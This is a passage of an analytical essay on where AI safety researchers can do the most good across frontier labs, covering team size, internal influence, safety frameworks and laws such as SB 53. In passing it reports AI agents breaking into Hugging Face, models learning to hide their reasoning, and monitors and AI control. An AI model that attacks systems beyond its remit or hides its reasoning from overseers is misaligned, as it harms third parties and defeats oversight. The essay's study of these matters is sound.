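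Even these need access, because ten people shut out of the most important project would achieve roughly as much as no safety staff at all. A different commenter listed three ways the ten could lose access. The company might keep its teams so separate that safety staff can't see the risky work. It might decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or, once AI does most of the work, a small trusted group could run the most advanced project in secret.

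Some cases have since cast doubt on the idea that a safety employee is easier to tolerate than to fire. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. The allegation is one side's claim in a legal dispute, but it concerns a lab with very few safety staff. A bigger team doesn't guarantee a secure job either. OpenAI reportedly broke up the group that assessed its models for catastrophic risks (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

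### Does Anthropic have too many safety researchers?

Shlegeris wrote about an imaginary company, but Xu had applied similar reasoning the year before to two real ones, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides the pull of Anthropic's pleasant workplace, Xu raised two practical points. DeepMind owns large numbers of computers, while Anthropic rents them and could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon started a competing effort and stopped renting to it. DeepMind had also recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had picked Anthropic for its location could reconsider.

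The worry about computers hasn't come true so far, as Anthropic is still among the leaders in 2026. The point about pleasant conditions has held up better. Suppose safety researchers care about both their impact and their daily lives, and some are undecided between the two labs. If Anthropic is nicer to work at and the pay is similar, DeepMind must be offering the undecided more useful work to make up for it. Anyone who doesn't mind the less pleasant conditions can then do more good at DeepMind. This breaks down if people judge their own impact badly, or if they join Anthropic without looking at DeepMind, as Xu had heard many do. But in the second case the imbalance between the labs is probably worse.

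Unpleasant conditions can also make people less productive, and Xu accepted that safety work at DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy. This matters most for people whose impact comes mainly from their own research, which Xu thought possible but not that plausible. Xu seems to have put more weight on what a strong safety department does for the whole company.

It's hard to check whether Anthropic has too many safety staff, because Olson's count doesn't separate them from DeepMind's. Even a precise split wouldn't settle the question, because staff are best allocated when an extra person would do the same amount of good at either lab. If Anthropic puts more of its safety staff's work into practice, it should have more of them than DeepMind. Some of the warmest replies to Xu's post also came from people at DeepMind who were inviting readers to join them.

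DeepMind is a fairly mild test of the argument, because it had an established safety team in 2024 and the AI Safety Index puts it in the leading group. Someone could accept everything Xu wrote and still think a safety job at xAI would be a waste of time.

### Who would take the job otherwise?

When someone turns down an offer, the job usually goes to another applicant or stays empty. At Anthropic, the runner-up for a safety role is quite likely to be another able person who worries about catastrophe, because the company has spent years attracting such people. A lab with little interest in catastrophic risk attracts fewer of them. If such a candidate turns down a job there, it might go to a decent engineer who has never thought much about misalignment, or the manager might spend the money on something else.

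Suppose a candidate would do ten units of good at Anthropic and the runner-up would do nine, so accepting the offer adds one. At a careless lab, resistance might limit the candidate to four units, but if the likely replacement would achieve only one, accepting adds three. In this invented example, the candidate makes three times as much difference at the careless lab, despite doing less than half as much good there.

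The calculation undervalues taking a job at Anthropic, because the rejected runner-up may take a safety job at DeepMind or an outside organisation, and the good they do there partly results from the first candidate's decision. The gain is larger if they would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI. If enough able applicants move between labs in this way, taking a job at Anthropic could add a safety researcher somewhere else.

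There is little evidence about how much the labs' applicant pools differ. Mikhail Samin thinks Anthropic's reputation helps it a lot in recruiting. He writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making models more capable because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, though they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or DeepMind. He thinks they are mistaken. His claim is about capabilities staff and he is a hostile observer, but it fits the idea that people worried about AI risk treat Anthropic differently from its rivals when they apply for jobs.

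A safety hire's impact depends on what their replacement would have worked on, as well as how good the replacement would have been. Z.ai's safety staff work on immediate product safety, and a manager who sees safety that way will hire people to do that work. A newcomer who cares about misalignment might then be the only person at the company working on it, if the manager allows it.

A candidate benefits from a careless lab's applicant pool only if the lab will hire them. A company that regards applicants who worry about safety as troublemakers will turn down the people who would make the most difference, and a lab with two or three safety staff may have no vacancies.

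### Ten ordinary people or ten chosen ones?

In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, Shah agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that a really well-selected group might do something, but thought ten safety researchers picked at random "probably don't accomplish much". Shlegeris conceded much of this, replying that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which are unusual but not unheard of among people who work on AI safety.

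The argument doesn't hold for ten ordinary hires, and neither side in the exchange claimed that it did. A small team mostly needs to get other people to accept small inconveniences, and research skill doesn't prepare anyone for that. The problem also exists at labs that are more sympathetic to safety. Shah told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that implementing safety work within a frontier company's competing constraints is a larger challenge than deciding what the work should be. Shah has also asked how much time staff should spend networking and building influence so that safeguards reach production. Since the question arises even for an established team like Shah's at DeepMind, one of three safety staff at xAI would have to spend far more of the week on that work.

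Speaking openly can also be risky. A list saved on 28 July 2026 by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. People who want to stay on good terms with their employer have evidently learned to be careful, and the ten would have to be more careful than most.

Ordinary hires can still be useful in a small team if someone on it can get things approved. If the engineers who run the company's systems trust one member of the team, a good programmer who joins can build what that member has persuaded others to accept. Without such a person, the same programmer may write excellent tools that no one uses. The first hire may therefore do very little, and the value of each additional hire may rise sharply once the team includes someone with influence, before diminishing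 returns set in.

"Ten is much better than zero" also describes a whole team, while a candidate is deciding whether to fill one place on it. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much a fourth person adds to a team of three. That would depend mostly on who the three are and whether the rest of the company has ever changed anything at their request.

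## Why might a safety hire achieve more at the lab with the strongest safety culture?

Safety staff learn from each other, share tools and run experiments on their employer's chips, so the same engineer may get far more done at one company than at another. The case for joining a thinly staffed lab leaves out this difference. If it is big enough, the hundredth person on a strong team could do more good than the fourth person on a weak one.

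### What a strong team gives a newcomer

A reply to Xu's post, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, argued that crowding may help. Strong researchers in one place can work together, learn from each other and comment on each other's drafts, so the returns compound. A newcomer who makes each of fifty colleagues 1% more productive adds the equivalent of half a researcher on top of their own work.

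Junior people probably gain most from a larger safety team, since a lab with two or three safety staff may have nobody with time to train them. An experienced researcher has more to teach than to learn, which is a reason to join a lab where people lack training.

The same commenter guessed that Anthropic gives its safety teams substantially more computing power per person than Google DeepMind does. That depends on a lab's total computing power, the share that goes to safety and the number of safety staff. Outsiders have decent estimates only of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI in 2025, and that OpenAI perhaps had slightly more than DeepMind, whose total is very uncertain. If OpenAI had twice Anthropic's chips and twice its safety staff, and both companies gave safety the same share, each safety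 researcher would get the same amount. In that case, Anthropic's researchers would get more only if Anthropic gave safety a larger share, which is plausible but unproven. A candidate can ask how much computing power people on the team used last month.

Lost research time is easier to reason about. If DeepMind's heavier politics and bureaucracy take two days of a five-day week instead of one, a researcher there has three days for research instead of four, a quarter less. The commenter, unlike Xu, thought losses like this probably mattered more than any influence a person might gain over the company. The commenter is probably right about researchers who don't like persuading managers.

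Freedom to publish doesn't clearly favour the lab with the best reputation. DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers is a drawback because models change so fast. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had begun sharing safety research sooner through a blog for work in progress, and had released its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. A candidate who wants to publish should ask which papers the team has had to hold back.

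### When strong people should work together

Whether safety researchers should work at the same lab also depends on whether their work is closer to the O-ring model, in which one weak part can make the whole effort fail, or the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection can catch what the others miss.

The O-ring picture comes from Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which treats a worker's skill as the probability that they do their task properly (explained in Collins, *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*). Multiplying the workers' probabilities gives the chance that the whole job succeeds. Kremer found that in such work, people who make few mistakes end up working with each other.

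In an invented example, two labs each have a safety project that needs two people to get their parts right. Of the four people available, two succeed 90% of the time and two succeed 50% of the time.

| Who works where | Chance of success at each lab | At least one lab succeeds | Both labs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pair at one lab, weaker pair at the other | 81% and 25% | 86% | 20% |
| One strong and one weaker person at each lab | 45% and 45% | 70% | 20% |

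Putting the strong pair together raises the expected number of successes from 0.90 to 1.06. For exportable research, one success anywhere is enough, so gathering the best people at one lab is the right policy. If a failure at either lab would be a catastrophe, both projects have to succeed, and the chance of that is the same however people are distributed, because the same four probabilities are multiplied. So the O-ring model supports concentrating talent at Anthropic only if one lab's success is worth a lot by itself.

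One person in the thread hoped Anthropic could become "the one actually good scaling lab" (meaning frontier lab). They believed having one would be very valuable, though they found it hard to explain why. In 2024 they judged that Anthropic still fell short. To change their mind, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why the problem is so hard and plan to argue, in some circumstances, for a worldwide shutdown of 20 years or more. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not.

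The O-ring model also affects how much a candidate adds compared with whoever would otherwise take the job. Suppose a candidate who succeeds 90% of the time would have a 90% partner at the strong lab and a 50% partner at the weak one. If the strong lab's runner-up succeeds 80% of the time, hiring the candidate raises the project's chance of success by nine percentage points. If the weak lab's runner-up succeeds only 40% of the time, the gain there is 25 points. Good partners multiply whatever a candidate adds, but in this example the candidate adds more at the weak lab whenever their advantage over the runner-up is more than 1.8 times as large there as at the strong lab.

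The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made famous in the study of accidents, weakens the case for the strong lab. If AI agents at each lab attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year and each safeguard misses 30% of what reaches it, a lab with four safeguards lets through about eight, and a fifth would stop roughly six of those. A lab with one safeguard lets through 300, and a second would stop 210. A person who builds an extra safeguard therefore stops about 37 times as many dangerous actions at the lab with one safeguard, provided the lab switches it on.

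Real safeguards overlap more than this. An attacker who gets past one text filter will often get past another that works the same way, so a second filter may stop far fewer than 210. Strong colleagues help because someone has to know where the existing safeguards fail before choosing what to build next.

Different safety jobs fit different pictures:

- Training a model to be honest is mostly O-ring work, because bad data, a badly chosen reward or a weak test can each spoil the result. The same goes for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, which can fail on one false premise.
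- Testing for dangerous capabilities is O-ring work too. If testers don't get a model to show its full ability, every later decision rests on a number that is too low.
- Filters on what users ask and what models answer are Swiss cheese, as are rewards for outsiders who report flaws.
- Some work is closer to what Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, calls foolproof, where two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent one. Reading through conversations that a monitor has flagged may be like this.

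So an outstanding alignment researcher has the best reason to look for outstanding colleagues, and someone who builds filters has much less.

### Do other labs copy the leader?

If rivals copy the most careful lab's practices, someone who improves those practices may make several companies' models safer. 80,000 Hours warns that an irresponsible company can have the opposite effect by making disregard for standards seem normal.

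The test case is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023, which promised stricter safeguards once a model reached set levels of dangerous capability. Reviewing the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and credited the policy with encouraging the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that followed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but others partly support it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three leading labs, says their policies have similar "bones".

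Governments are the main alternative explanation for the spread of safety frameworks. According to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by the time of the survey. More than half of the twelve or so frameworks appeared or were announced only in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The Seoul promise can't account for OpenAI's first framework, which came earlier, but it probably explains many of the later ones. Law has since become another motive. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework alongside its original to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

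A fair reading is that Anthropic's example sped up something that several governments then made normal. How much sooner it happened is anyone's guess.

### What the copies left out

Publishing a framework is easy, so the better test is whether rivals copied the demanding parts. They took the outline but mostly left out the means of enforcing it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18% and the lowest was 8%. Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for carrying out the policy. No other company scored above 25% on that criterion, and most scored zero.

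A company that adopted the best existing version of every measure would score 54%, so companies, including Anthropic, still have plenty to copy from each other. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading American labs. Nvidia scored well for its regular safety drills, and the Emirati company G42 for its yearly outside audits, though SaferAI, where the scorers worked, had helped write G42's framework. The scores cover only documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may be better or worse. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the model card that would normally contain them.

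Outsiders can also struggle to tell whether a company has followed its framework. In a 2026 dispute over safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics found the wording clear, and no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* pointed out.

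Loopholes may spread between labs as easily as safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same danger level without equivalent ones. DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, let it justify a release partly by how little risk the model added beyond competitors' models. DeepMind may have copied the idea or reached it independently, since both companies face the same competition. Williams and Freund worry that others will treat Anthropic's February 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. DeepMind has moved in the other direction on one point, introducing a lower tier of warning levels meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, in an April 2026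 addition to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

If rivals do copy Anthropic's retreats on safety, that strengthens one argument for joining it, because someone who prevents a retreat there may prevent several elsewhere. The argument applies only to the few people with a say over such decisions.

Technical methods may spread between labs more reliably than promises. Anthropic built filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and began using them as part of a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. It reports that some other companies have since added similar filters. Their results vary, as Google's failure in FAR.AI's test suggests. Still, a working example makes it harder for a rival's managers to call the measure impractical, which may be the best answer to the objection that a safeguard built at Anthropic protects only Claude.

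Safety norms don't have to start at the lab with the strongest safety culture. In research published in 2025, OpenAI warned against training models on their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, because a model may learn to hide what it is doing. It also joined a wider working paper that made the same case. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally done a limited amount of this training with some released models, had fixed the problem and had found no clear evidence of damage. A norm shaped by people at several organisations led the company to admit a mistake, which is better evidence of a change in practice than another published framework would be.

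Methods can also spread when staff move between labs, but few technical staff leave Anthropic, so few take its methods to competitors. Some of the influence may instead go through outside organisations. For example, Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR, which now tests several labs' models.

### Carlsmith and the cost of concentration

Joe Carlsmith weighed many of these considerations before joining Anthropic in November 2025. The work on Claude's character attracted Carlsmith most, as an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge that Carlsmith said suited an unusual background like his own. After years of writing about alignment from a distance, Carlsmith also wanted to see firsthand how a lab puts alignment ideas into practice.

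Carlsmith took seriously the objection to the job itself that most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replied that a model could cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, as King Midas was ruined by getting what he asked for, and that many cases are neither clearly obedience nor clearly disobedience. The content of the instructions may also affect how well training makes a model follow them, and it matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

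The post also grants that Anthropic may already be absorbing too much of the field's talent. Its list of possible harms goes beyond group-think and a reluctance to criticise the company:

- Working at Anthropic may become a mark of status, with bad effects on the field.
- Some of the people there would do more good elsewhere.
- The whole field may depend too heavily on one company.

If the role is good enough, this person wouldn't do more good somewhere else. But their joining still adds to the other harms, which fall mostly on the rest of the field. Each hire adds only a little, so people can easily conclude that their own case is an exception.

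The danger of depending on one company is the easiest to quantify. Suppose each of two labs has a 20% chance of reaching a point where its leaders stop listening to safety staff. If all the safety staff work at one lab, there is a 20% chance that they all lose influence. If half work at each and the labs' outcomes are independent, the chance is 4%. On average, the same number of people keep their influence either way, so spreading out helps only if having nobody with influence would be especially bad. The real difference is probably smaller, because both labs face the same competitive pressure.

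In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith argues mainly that he found a better job at Anthropic than elsewhere, and adds that concentrating safety staff at one lab also has benefits, such as more colleagues with a similar focus. The post leaves out the details of the alternatives, so readers can't check the comparison. One commenter thought that many people with an offer from Anthropic could do something more ambitious, but that outsiders rarely know enough about team fit or motivation to judge a particular case.

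Others can give the same answer only if they can name the work and say why another lab couldn't offer it. A philosopher who has spent years writing about how AI systems should behave can do that for the job of shaping Claude. It would be much harder for an engineer joining a large team to do work that DeepMind also needs.

In a footnote, Carlsmith lists good things a careful lab could do, including setting norms for the industry, sharing alignment research and pushing for the right regulations, but distrusts any case for impact that relies on Anthropic doing them at great cost to its business. By that standard, a candidate should give most weight to benefits that cost the company little, such as good colleagues, time for research and permission to publish.

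## How do company size and receptive leaders change what one employee can do?

A safeguard that slows a product or delays a release has a downside for the company, so an employee who wants one needs someone else to agree. The employee can do the work before anyone requests it, advise the decision-maker, hold a formal power to refuse, or act with colleagues. Each of these works differently in a company of 500 people than in one of 50,000.

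### Doing the work before anyone requests it

Neel Nanda, who ran the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work on the inside, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that big AI companies "are not efficient markets internally". He found plenty of useful safety work that nobody objected to but nobody had got round to doing, though he had expected all profitable work to be taken already and any other work to be forbidden. People in machine learning tend to fix existing faults and distrust predictions, so nobody takes on problems that need long preparation.

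A bigger company probably has more of these gaps, but more people also have to agree to a change. In Nanda's example, a researcher finds the part of Gemini that represents "be ethical" and wants to switch it on permanently. The extra computation is tiny, but the researcher would have to alter the heavily optimised code that runs the model for its users, and every other team that relies on that code would have to check whether the change affects them. A separate program that only reads the model's answers meets much less resistance.

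Suppose each person who must approve a change independently says yes 90% of the time. A change that needs three people's approval gets through 73% of the time, and one that needs ten people's approval gets through 35% of the time. So an employee at a large lab is better off choosing safeguards that affect few other teams, even if they are a little less effective.

Shah similarly told Wiblin that Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah says DeepMind cares about safety, but advises outsiders to treat it as apathetic and to bring a simple fix with evidence that nothing else gets worse. A new test, a monitor or a set of training examples is usually easy enough to add.

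Nanda also recommends finding people who want the same technique for other reasons. Once a company has built a monitor to catch cheating on coding tasks, a safety employee needs to make only a small request to add a check for deception.

### Advising the person who decides

Nanda thinks that above roughly 1,000 people a company can no longer act like a single decision-maker. Leaders delegate, and disputed questions move up the hierarchy to someone senior enough to settle them. An employee can have a lot of influence by being the person that leader trusts on safety. Nanda advises being a neutral expert who also says when a scare is overblown, because leaders stop listening to someone who describes everything as dangerous. He credits Shah with moving DeepMind in safer directions largely in this way.

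Very few people hold that position. Nanda said most of DeepMind's safety staff help by giving a few senior people better evidence and finished code. Beth Barnes of METR was more pessimistic when she spoke to Wiblin earlier in 2025. She thought many technical people join labs hoping to sway big decisions, then spend their time on research and never learn the skills needed for internal politics. Nanda partly agreed. A junior hire at a large lab therefore depends on the senior person above them, and should find out who that is and when the company last changed a plan on their advice.

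A new model may change more minds than even a trusted adviser does. Shah's team used to survey DeepMind researchers about what had changed their views on safety, and with about one exception they named an improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4. That makes preparation valuable. Nanda wants safety teams to have fixes ready before a problem becomes urgent, since people trying to unblock a launch will take whatever works quickly.

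### Holding a formal power to refuse

A sign-off lasts longer than an adviser's standing because it still applies after a friendly executive leaves. Shah still dislikes the idea because he thinks having a veto means treating the rest of the company as an enemy. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

Nanda describes the thresholds in safety frameworks as a way of creating "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off DeepMind's early warning for models that could help with cyberattacks, people with other priorities became interested in building defences before the model was dangerous.

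The best evidence on formal standing comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had less exposure to extreme losses during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

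A cautious bank board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, and although Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this statistically, such corrections are rarely complete. Risk officers also have decades of data on losses and a regulator who examines the books, while an AI lab's head of safety has to argue about harms that mostly haven't happened. But the index is still a good source of interview questions, such as whether the head of safety is an executive and how often they meet the board.

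### Acting with colleagues

80,000 Hours thinks an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one, by raising concerns, organising complaints or eventually resigning. It also warns that this often changes nothing and can backfire. It advises taking the job for other reasons and treating any influence over the lab's culture as a bonus.

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how many like-minded people it takes to change a group's convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups. In each round, the software paired people up and asked both to name the face in the same photograph. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, so every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.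 The old name survived where confederates made up less than about 25% of a group, but most of the group switched at 25% or more. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference.

This would be encouraging if a lab resembled the experiment, but the two differ in important ways. The participants didn't care which name won, whereas people at a lab have strong views about delaying a launch. None of the participants had a boss who could settle the matter, and the confederates weren't risking their careers.

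Taken literally, the threshold is also far out of reach. Safety staff were about 3.4% of employees at four leading labs on Olson's rough count, and a quarter of a 5,000-person company is 1,250 people. OpenAI's employees did force a decision in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave and the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. But they made up over 90% of the company and were acting in support of their leader.

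The size of the group making a decision may matter more than the size of the company. If eight people review a release, two of them make up a quarter of the group. One well-placed person could therefore have more influence at a large lab with small review committees than at a small lab where the founder decides alone.

### Who can overrule safety staff?

| Lab | Type of company | Where safety advice goes | Who can overrule it |
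|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a very large company | Up through managers to the executives in charge of Gemini | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai |
| Meta | AI teams inside a very large company | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |
| OpenAI | Large independent company | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, though a board committee can delay a release |
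| Anthropic | Large independent company | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | The chief executive, who answers to the board |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | No procedure that outside reviewers could find | Elon Musk |

No lab lets its safety staff stop a release on their own authority. At DeepMind, Shah takes a concern to Anca Dragan. She used to head safety and, when Shah described this arrangement, was helping to lead the final stage of Gemini's training. If Dragan agrees, she can recommend against the launch, but Pichai can still go ahead. A sympathetic person in charge of part of the product may be more useful than a seat on an advisory committee. But the arrangement depends on who is in those jobs, and Hassabis, who founded DeepMind partly out of concern about safety, handed over day-to-day management in August.

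OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the company said in 2024 could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. Below the board, one vice president has run both research and safety since July. That could bring safety closer to the main decisions, or it could leave no executive whose only job is to raise safety objections.

Under the policy in force at Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and which gained the right to choose most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change those terms, so anyone relying on the trust should check how the November listing affected it.

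Meta and xAI have the simplest structures, since each has one person whom nobody inside can outvote. At xAI, few people stand between an employee and Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, so an employee who persuaded him might get a safeguard adopted in days. If he refused, they could not appeal to anyone else inside the company. Outcomes vary more at such a lab than at DeepMind, and a newcomer with no access to the owner is likely to get a bad one.

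In an 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said he wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, but thinks many people would achieve little at labs that resist safety work. Those who would do well there know how to get things done in organisations, spot opportunities on their own, and can work happily with people they disagree with on important questions. They also keep their own opinions when surrounded by people who think differently. Nanda finds this somewhat hard himself, and says anyone who is no better at it than he is probably shouldn't go.

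### Is Google DeepMind too large to shift?

The sharpest disagreement about company size came in the replies to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. Ray, who hoped Anthropic could become the one good lab, guessed that DeepMind was "just too intractably far gone". Ray had spent at least tens of hours learning about both companies' cultures and trying to influence them.

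Ray thinks a company's official decision-making process becomes "fake" by default, and its actual decisions follow its incentives. Staff can correct this only if enough of them notice. In Ray's view, DeepMind was too large and complex, and too few people there were alert to the problem. Anthropic had the same problem, but its leaders and staff were close enough to a threshold that fixing it seemed possible. Ray added that equally pessimistic predictions about OpenAI had come true.

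One commenter replied that published alignment research is valuable wherever it comes from, and that a few more researchers at DeepMind wouldn't worsen the race between companies. The answer was that Xu had asked where a person's presence would do good beyond their own research. Another commenter thought people overestimated Anthropic's lead on safety, because DeepMind had thought more about international cooperation and Hassabis had backed a "CERN for AI", a shared project modelled on the European physics laboratory. The same commenter conceded that Google makes the final decisions, and that it had seemed neutral or hostile towards SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that Anthropic eventually judged would do more good than harm. Someone recruiting for DeepMind's alignment team said that every leading lab should have a good safety team.

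Both sides can be right, because they want different things from a safety team. Ray wants a company that would stop if it had to, and no ordinary hire is likely to bring that about at Google. The others want Gemini to be safer than it would otherwise be, and the record on that is better. Shah expects DeepMind to rest its case that Gemini is safe from misalignment largely on AI control, an approach Redwood Research developed, and the company's security team was hiring engineers for it in late 2025. The work may still be slower at DeepMind. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that some safety researchers there have more difficulty getting resources, though this is second-hand and comes from a few of the writer's acquaintances.

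The threshold argument implies that an extra person matters most at a company just short of the threshold, and hardly at all at one far below it or safely past it. Ray placed Anthropic just short in 2024. Since then, Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and sold shares to the public, which probably puts it further below the threshold. Hassabis's step back also weakens the other side's case.

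### What the law adds

An employee who can't persuade a manager may still be able to point out that the company is about to break the law. That argument works even with leaders who don't care about catastrophic risk, so outside rules should help safety staff most at reluctant labs.

The main example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about their compliance. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

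SB 53 makes the promises in a company's safety framework legally binding, but the company still writes the framework and can weaken it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. An employee who writes the framework at a careless lab therefore has more influence than before the law, because the company must follow any commitment its executives approve.

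SB 53 also protects staff who report problems. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a breach of the law to the authorities. Those whose work involves the risk of critical incidents can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board every quarter. For a junior employee at a very large company, this may be the only dependable way to get a concern to the directors.

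These protections have serious gaps, though. The danger has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, although a victim can also sue for damages. Contractors get no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. The protections apply only to people with Californian employment contracts, so they don't cover DeepMind's staff in London.

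In its first big test, California's SB 53 did not cover the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

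SB 53 may matter more at xAI than it did at first. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large developer under the law and put xAI in the category with lighter requirements. Because the revenue test includes affiliates, joining SpaceX has probably made xAI a large developer too.

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. An employee at one of these companies who lacks computing power can cite that commitment. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, though the EU's AI Act binds both. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose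 models and extends the EU's whistleblower protection to breaches of the Act.

New York and Illinois now also have frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California has passed two laws on auditing, but neither forces a lab to accept an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by mid-November whether to require independent checks, auditors based inside the companies and emergency shutdown powers. A task force at the federal Justice Department is targeting California's AI laws, so a candidate can't assume that SB 53 will still be in force to support them in a few years.

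## What has happened to safety staff who met resistance?

Few of the known disputes between safety staff and their employers were mainly about a breach of the law. The best-documented ones were about computing power, permission to publish, and how freely staff could talk to outside experts. Most of them took place at OpenAI, the lab with the most safety staff by Olson's count.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

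OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and promised it 20% of the company's existing computing power. Both leaders resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups.

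Safety may not have been the only reason the team lost chips. Its leader, Sutskever, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, though he publicly regretted it within days. A team whose leader had not fallen out with Altman might have kept more of its chips.

OpenAI soon announced a replacement of sorts. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead a new Safety and Security Committee, which would make recommendations on critical safety decisions. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee of the board. In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked OpenAI about its employment practices and how it was meeting its public safety commitments. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole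 company. This sounded like the old promise, except that any team's work could now count towards it.

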